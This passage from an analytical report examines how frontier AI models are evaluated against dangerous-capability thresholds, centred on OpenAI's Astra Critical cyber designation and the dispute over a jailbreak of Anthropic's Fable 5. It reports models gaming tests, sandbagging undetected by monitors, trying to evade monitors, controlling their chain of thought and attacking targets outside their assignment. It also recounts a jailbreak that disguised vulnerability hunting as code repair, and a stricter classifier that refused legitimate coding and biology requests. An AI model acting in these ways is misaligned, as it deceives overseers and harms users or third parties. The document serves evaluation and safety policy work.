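Outside evaluators usually have less access and time. Many can only send the model questions and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that UK AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that more access and time would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they now miss.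 This could also reduce false alarms, since evaluators could rerun doubtful results. Finding nothing dangerous after four days of sending questions is weak evidence that a determined attacker would find nothing in six months.

### The wording of the levels

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. The table quotes the key words of OpenAI's cyber levels and paraphrases Anthropic's levels.

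| Level | What the model must be able to do | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | How hardened is "reasonably"? Which flaws are relevant? |
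| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | "Without human intervention", find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone | How many systems are "many"? What counts as intervention, or as novel? |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Give significant help to people with a basic technical background in making known chemical or biological weapons | How much help is significant, and compared with what? |
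| Anthropic, CB-2 | Give significant help in making novel chemical or biological weapons | The same, and how different a weapon must be to count as novel |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences against attack. Those terms are fairly clear, but an evaluator who watches a model break into two hardened systems still has to decide whether two counts as "many" and whether a person who supplied the source code and restarted a stalled run has "intervened".

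The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber level vague and the Critical one extremely high. It warned that a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work, and so do great damage without reaching High. The word "including" in OpenAI's definition arguably lets OpenAI count such a model as High anyway, but the Safety Advisory Group would decide whether to do so.

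OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability has no meaningful equivalent in Anthropic's CB-1 or CB-2, because a model skilled at hacking may know no biology. The two companies' biology levels seem easier to compare, since both distinguish known weapons from novel ones, but they can still classify the same model differently. Suppose a model connected to laboratory robots could make a known, legally regulated pathogen without human involvement. OpenAI would call that Critical, because its definition covers "a regulated or novel biological threat" if the model completes the whole process alone. Anthropic's CB-2 would not apply, because the pathogen is not novel.

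The companies may also use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. By that standard, a model released in 2026 could reach the High threshold even if it added nothing to what its competitors already offered. An evaluator who measured marginal risk against other current models would find no added risk from the same model, and both findings could be correct.

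OpenAI's own documents use more than one test of cyber danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model that taught thousands of beginners to use well-known attacks would fit that description but still be far below the Critical threshold. OpenAI has since proposed common capability thresholds for the industry, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported.

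### How OpenAI designated Astra

OpenAI was already using its levels as a precaution before Astra. In late 2025 it announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One reason was that scores had risen quickly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. Treating a model as High is a weaker claim than finding that it is High, so a reader comparing labels across models needs to know which one the company meant.

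On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessment, and it published no scores with the announcement. Under this standard, a company restricts a model unless it can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This avoids running the model under weaker controls while the company looks for proof of danger, but it will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless.

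The provisional label immediately led OpenAI to pause any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypt the model's weights and restrict its access to networks and tools. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, having previously monitored only training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an automated monitor's most serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The same announcement describes a two-week pause in training, but that pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so not all of it can be attributed to the label.

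OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, changed the wording from "cannot rule out" to "meets". The system card, published two days later, gave more detail. Some of the scores were striking, but not all of them were informative.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warned that the score could be inflated because Astra's training data might have included old flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled one from another year and used that to take control, which still earned full marks. OpenAI therefore built a smaller test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

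Other tests gave the following results.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 compiled programs function, best of four tries (SRE-Bench) | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking tools similar to those inside OpenAI's own systems (Sandbox Bench) | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
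| The "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber | Irregular | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attacks with many steps, solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra was at least as good as its predecessor on all of these, and usually much better. But OpenAI does not define the Critical level by comparison with the previous model, and the text of the cyber section gives no score at which a model becomes Critical. OpenAI had retired the tests it used for High because models were scoring too well on them.

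The most relevant evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, but the experts were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the official version's defences, so they asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

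Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also saw Astra find serious unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That appears to conflict with OpenAI's result, although the two teams may have defined "fully hardened" differently, and Irregular tested without access to the public internet.

There is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in real, defended software with very little help. The evidence that it met the rest of the definition is thinner. OpenAI's experts described only two hardened targets, while the definition requires "many", and neither document shows that Astra could produce exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI's plain-language summary of the finding omits that phrase and replaces "without human intervention" with the slightly weaker condition that nobody guides each step.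 Given the harm that could result from missing a real danger, OpenAI had good reason to apply the label anyway. But another company could have applied the same definition to the same results and rated Astra only High.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently and released Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical designation. It limited the model's most advanced cyber uses to a small group. Critical status requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI judged that it had met both requirements.

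It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise in the 2025 framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, and the September documents use the 2025 definition. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before the designation.

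OpenAI wrote the controls it announced in August after the model existed, so no outsider could have known in advance what controls a Critical label would require. OpenAI could fairly reply that these controls were the missing specification, and they were burdensome. By November it had made the process more regular. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

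### How the method changes the answer

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it exploits a weakness in the test to get credit without doing the work.

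Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It solves the task honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%. If testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. The same ten attempts put the model above 50% under the last two rules and below it under the first. Across many tasks of different lengths, the three rules can produce very different estimates of the model's capability.

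If a government required a special review for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under the 11.3-hour estimate but not under the 71-hour or 270-hour estimates. There is no neutral way to choose among them. Someone worried about automated research might count cheating on a programming task as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can write the program, while someone worried about hacking might find the cheating more alarming than an honest solution. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a 40-hour threshold would be beyond what its test can measure well.

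The software around a model can matter just as much. Evaluators connect a model to a harness, a program that passes it the task, carries out its actions and manages its memory. On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize, which runs tests of general reasoning, published two scores for it on the same set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

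The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same support. For a safety threshold, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. These puzzles do not measure danger, but the choice of harness also affects scores on tests that do. If a rule sets the threshold at 80% without naming a harness, the tester can decide the outcome by choosing one.

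Even when the method stays the same, chance affects the result. UK AISI runs a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must attack from start to finish. One version of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in the spring, completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the later version was twice as good.

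If one version of a model succeeds in three of ten runs and another in six of ten, that is too little data to show that the second is more capable. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second, so the intervals largely overlap. If the versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would still appear about 37% of the time. With 100 runs each and the same proportions, the intervals would shrink to roughly 21–40% and 50–70%, which would be good evidence of a real difference.

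If the threshold were a 50% success rate, an evaluator could not say with confidence whether either version had crossed it, because both intervals contain 50%. Even a model that failed all ten runs could have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

If the threshold is that a model *can* complete the attack, one valid success is enough, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had already met it. More runs are needed only to estimate how often the model succeeds, which matters for judging how many attempts an attacker would need. Extra runs on the same range would not show how the model performs against a different network, or against human defenders who notice the intrusion and respond.

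### Ability and inclination

In September, UK AISI reported a test of a pre-release version of Astra with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This completion rate depends on both the model's inclination to start an attack unprompted and its ability to succeed. If both models started an attack in 30% of runs, then Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, and the whole difference is in ability. If both instead succeeded in half of their attempts, then Sol started an attack in about 13% of runs and Astra in 58%, and the whole difference is in inclination. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by counting all attempts, including failed ones, but not from the completion rates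 alone.

Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of the runs, so it must have started one in at least that share. This gives a minimum for how often it was inclined to attack. That is worrying for a release decision, whatever the balance between inclination and capability. However, the test had the filters off, so it does not show how often the public version would complete an attack.

OpenAI had run its own test of unrequested attacks, in which the two models ranked in the opposite order. The company built "honeypots", tempting but forbidden targets, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

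Several differences could explain the conflict. OpenAI counted attempts, while UK AISI counted completed attacks. The scenarios differed, and the versions of Astra may have differed too. OpenAI's training may also have taught Astra to avoid the particular kind of temptation that led to the Hugging Face attack, but not the kind in UK AISI's scenario. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is the right way to interpret a result of zero, and UK AISI's later result supports it.

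### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes tell that it is in a test, because simulated networks tend to be small and tidy, company names may be invented, and the task may look like many others from training. Some intermediate versions of Astra picked up a clue of this sort in a biology test, where they had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target. They weren't supposed to know how many answers were correct, but the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true", and they inferred that there was only one. OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

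That model used the clue to improve its score. A model could also use one to behave well while it believes someone is watching. For example, a model might recognise nine tests out of ten and always behave well in those, but misbehave in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Evaluators would then record misbehaviour in only 2% of runs. If the model never mistook real work for a test, it would misbehave with real users 20% of the time, ten times as often as in the evaluation.

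There is some evidence that Astra could hide what it was doing. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, even monitors built to look for that behaviour did not detect it. Astra also had much more control than Sol or GPT-5.5 over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. Researchers tested this by giving the models odd instructions about how to reason, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

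Astra did most of this because OpenAI told it to, so the results show its ability but give very little evidence of its inclination. OpenAI does report some cases in which information about the monitor was enough to make Astra try to evade it, which OpenAI had not seen with Sol. However, Astra had difficulty hiding reasoning that it needed to solve a problem. In a sabotage test, a specially designed monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught almost every attempt.

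Test awareness affects some results more than others. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or it may have held back. Test awareness can also make a model seem more or less inclined to do something than it really is. A model might attack a simulated network *because* it recognises the simulation and concludes that nobody will get hurt, which would make UK AISI's 29.2% an overestimate of what it would do elsewhere.

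Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model may be sandbagging, evaluators should either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored. The second remedy is sensible, but OpenAI does not specify how to calculate the limit. If a model scores 40% against a threshold of 60%, someone still has to decide whether it could have scored 20 points higher.

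## Testing safeguards and grading a bypass

A developer whose model could do serious harm may still release it if the safeguards are good enough. The June dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its safeguards were good enough. Evidence has since cleared up part of the dispute, but the main technical question is still open.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives Anthropic's strongest hacking models to organisations for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

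Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite those protections. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and Anthropic received the order from Commerce at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

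Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations, writing that the talks had made "significant progress" (DeepLearning.AI, *Fable’s Return and Fallout*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number of organisations at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide the next day.

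Lutnick attached three conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. None of the three conditions sets a measurable level of protection, so other developers can't use them to work out how strong their own safeguards need to be.

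### Classifiers and the safety margin

Fable 5 is trained to refuse some requests, and its past use is monitored. It also has safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and can block the model from answering.

Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* describes how Anthropic built an early version of its classifiers in 2025. Researchers wrote rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Jailbreaks worked 86% of the time on a version of Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals by less than 1% and computing costs by nearly 24%. These figures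 come from testing an older Claude model against the attacks of early 2025, so they don't apply to Fable 5.

Requests about hacking are hard to classify because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. In July Anthropic published the four categories that Fable's cyber classifiers are designed to distinguish. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
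|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
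| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The line between the two middle categories depends on what other models can find, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to repair a file sends the same request whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts in the world would spot. The classifier applied to the answer has more information, but still no direct evidence of whether a rival model could have found the flaw.

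Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin, which means blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose that a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and that 100 of a day's million requests are harmful. If Anthropic blocks everything above 70, it might stop 90 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. If it widens the margin by blocking everything above 40, it might stop nine more harmful requests and 19,000 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but any classifier that makes mistakes involves this kind of tradeoff. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any of its earlier models and expected users to find it frustrating.

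The margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of it. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It gave no numerical threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. The non-profit FAR.AI uses a cut-off of 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, so a technique that worked on 60% of them would not count as universal, though few people would call it narrow.

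### What the Amazon researchers did

The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy of the report and asked for her view, and she said it was not paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the job as an ordinary repair, it complied. They then turned its output, in several steps and partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs.

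Moussouris concluded that the model was working as it should. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and in her view nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

A script that tests a repair often attempts the attack and checks that it fails. On a machine without the repair, the attack may succeed. This helps explain how one side could see a defensive test and the other an exploit. Anthropic classes repairing simple flaws as benign and writing exploits as high-risk, which Fable 5 should block, so its categories don't settle how to treat a script that could be either. On 12 June Anthropic described the technique as a way of finding a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It didn't disclose the exploit code until 30 June.

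Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with other models. It reported that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, produced the same demonstration for the single exploit. If that is right, an attacker could already get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere.

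The comparison is less informative about what the technique could have produced on other code. Strong and weak models both find easy flaws, so finding them doesn't distinguish one from the other. The same rewording might also have led Fable 5 to much harder flaws that only a model of its class could find. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published results cover only the flaws in the report.

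Whether Anthropic is right that the same standard would halt all new releases depends on what the standard was. If any bypass is enough to require a model's withdrawal, the warning is fair, because Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. But the government may have meant that a bypass is unacceptable only when the model is far more capable than anything else on the market. Most new models would pass under that rule, and only the leading one would need nearly perfect safeguards. Commerce never said publicly which rule it was applying.

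### The government's reasons

The government's public explanation was brief. Bove reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, and Sobhan reported a specific concern about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* relayed a claim from anonymous sources that a China-linked group might have reached Mythos through the bypass, but advised readers to treat it as unconfirmed.

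One can build a better argument from these pieces than any official has made in public. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep ordinary users from them. Friendly researchers got past those safeguards within days of the launch and reported it. A foreign intelligence service that found another bypass would keep it secret. Commerce could reverse a suspension, as it later did, but it could not take a working exploit back from an attacker.

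This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose customers could already use its cyber abilities without a bypass. Commerce might have worried about foreign nationals among those customers, but the Amazon report would have been irrelevant to that concern.

The argument also cannot be checked, because the government has published no analysis of the Amazon report and no test comparing Fable 5 with other models. The public record doesn't show what persuaded Commerce to lift the controls, either. Lutnick may have been satisfied by a new classifier, by the three commitments or by evidence that the bypass had never mattered much. Other developers would draw a different lesson from each about what to do before their next release.

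### Which claims others have checked

Much of what the public knows about the bypass and the repair comes from Anthropic, which had a product to get back on sale.

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence from others |
|---|---|
| The bypass gave access only to routine defensive work | Moussouris agreed after reading the report, in a copy that Anthropic supplied |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | No published outside test |
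| No tester had found a universal jailbreak | FAR.AI also found none, but it published its results after Anthropic had tightened the safeguards |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | No published outside test |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" | No published statement from CAISI |

The claim about CAISI matters because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. If its testers thought that highly of the original safeguards, then by the end of June at the latest, the department had expert advice that was hard to reconcile with the stated reason for its own order. But the testers may have done the tests only after 12 June. "Extraordinarily strong" also leaves out how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded and what the successful ones obtained. CAISI could have published those details, but in June officials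 told it to stop releasing its assessments.

FAR.AI's test gives a better idea of how Fable 5 compares with its competitors. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, researchers split known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

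The result supports Anthropic's view that Fable 5 was among the best-protected models available, though it applies to the model after the June changes. It doesn't address the government's worry about foreign intelligence agencies, for whom $14,000 is a trivial sum. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed a low-effort attacker. It found that expertise could increase the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also tested only for universal jailbreaks, and the Amazon finding was not one.

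Press assessments are less informative. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but acknowledged that it knew very little about the specifics.

### What the stricter classifier cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It published the 99% success rate but no figure for this increase, so nobody outside the company can weigh the added protection against the extra false alarms.

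Within days of the change, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new cyber classifier probably didn't cause the biology refusals, since Fable 5 had separate restrictions on biology from the start. Anthropic promised to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests.

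Much of the harm from blocking falls on programmers who repair insecure code, because their requests look most like the Amazon technique. A weaker model answers the blocked requests. This may make no difference for a simple bug, but for a subtle one the programmer loses the help Fable 5 could have given.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeats the Amazon technique would therefore still get a capable model, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. So if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier prevented very little harm and made Fable 5 worse for honest users. The classifier may have been well worth that drawback if the bypass could have exposed harder flaws.

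### What a 99% block rate means

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it blocks 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is just under 10% for 10 attempts and about 95% for 300. If the safeguard blocked 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who tried 100 times would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

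Real attempts are rarely independent. If one wording in every hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average block rate is still 99%. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result, while one who sends 100 different randomly chosen wordings has about a 63% chance. Once somebody posts a working wording online, anyone who copies it succeeds on the first try.

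Attackers also learn from refusals, which tends to make later attempts more likely to succeed. But the developer can close an account after the fifth suspicious request or retrain the classifier once it sees an attack working, and then the attacker doesn't get 100 attempts under the same conditions.

Evidence is mixed on whether repeated attempts help attackers get past safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an automated study of three Anthropic models, found that successful attacks usually worked within one or two revisions, so further attempts added little. In that study, 2.72% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8. But a tracker launched in December by the start-up Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New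 Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The two used different models and attacks, so both findings may be right. A tester should measure success after one, ten and 100 attempts instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

Even a reliable block rate isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. A classifier that refused every request would score 100% but make the model useless. The rate also doesn't measure how harmful the failures are. Anthropic said that in the small fraction of cases where the new classifier fails, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. In that case 99% may be more than enough, but even 99.9% might be too low if each failure produced a working attack on a bank. The decision also depends on how many people try, the marginal risk, and how quickly the developer would notice an attack.

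### Grading the severity of a bypass

Anthropic proposed a common scale for bypasses in the post announcing Fable's return, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. In early July Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It has four criteria:

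- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

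The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which others may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process, and the jailbreak counts as CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a basic database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

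In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it aims to give developers a common method for deciding which bypasses need attention. It scores nearly the same four criteria from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain and scope make up a severity score, and ease of deployment and discovery make up a likelihood score. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

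Version 1.0 describes the ends of each scale more concretely. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A scope of 3 means the technique works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without a redesign. Two scorers can still disagree about how to apply these descriptions.

Both systems grade a bypass but mostly don't specify the response. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but did not commit to withdrawing a model at any severity level. A developer that grades a bypass of its own product also has a financial interest in scoring the capability gain as zero, because that score makes the rest of the assessment unnecessary.

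Anthropic also opened a channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the channel as unusually transparent but narrow, since it pays nothing and excludes biological and chemical jailbreaks. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Without such a channel, a developer may first hear of a serious bypass from someone who has already reported it to the government.

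### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table below scores the Amazon finding on the Frontier Model Forum's 0-to-3 scale. One column accepts Anthropic's account, and the other makes the assumptions most favourable to the order that still fit what is publicly known. The scores are judgements, and another scorer could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the assumptions most favourable to the order |
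|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | **0.** Weaker public models produce the same results | **3.** The technique also finds flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find |
| Breadth | **1.** It works on several simple flaws, but only for repair work | **2.** It works on almost any code and produces exploits as well as repairs |
| Ease of weaponisation | **1.** Experts had to carry out several steps by hand | **3.** An attacker could automate those steps |
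| Discoverability | **3.** Programmers make such requests every day | **3.** Anyone could think of it |
| Result | Informational, because capability gain is zero | 11 out of 12 |

The two accounts agree on discoverability, though Anthropic's argument makes this easy to miss. An attacker is more likely to stumble on an ordinary request than an unusual one. On breadth, even the column that favours the government goes no higher than 2. An attacker can disguise a search for flaws as a repair job, but it is hard to see how the same disguise would get Fable 5 to write ransomware.

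They differ somewhat on how easy weaponisation is. Moussouris's description of a multistep, manual process supports Anthropic's position, but a competent programmer can often automate steps that a researcher did by hand.

Most of the disagreement depends on capability gain, because the other scores don't matter if it is zero. Testers could settle much of the dispute by collecting 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and the best other public models miss, then checking how many the original version of Fable 5 finds with the Amazon technique. If it found 40, the government's fear was well founded. If it found none, the true success rate on similar flaws would probably be below about 6%, and Anthropic's account would look right. Neither side has published such a test, though CAISI and Anthropic both had the access needed to run one during the 18 days.

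The answer would also depend on the date, because both frameworks measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have been very serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

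The baseline for Fable 5 rose within months. By September, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had produced complete exploits for Google Chrome in 50 of 410 runs in an Anthropic test, compared with 56 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but it cited a CAISI report that also rated the two models' exploit abilities as similar. A bypass that deserved a 3 for capability gain in June might therefore have deserved a 1 in October, without any change to Fable 5.

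A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which bypass to repair first, since there is little urgency in blocking what attackers can already download. It works less well as a rule for release, because if each new model adds a little to what attackers can do, every bypass may score low against the previous model even as the total danger grows. A regulator worried about that would also need a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools OpenAI uses for its own thresholds.

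## Release to approved customers only

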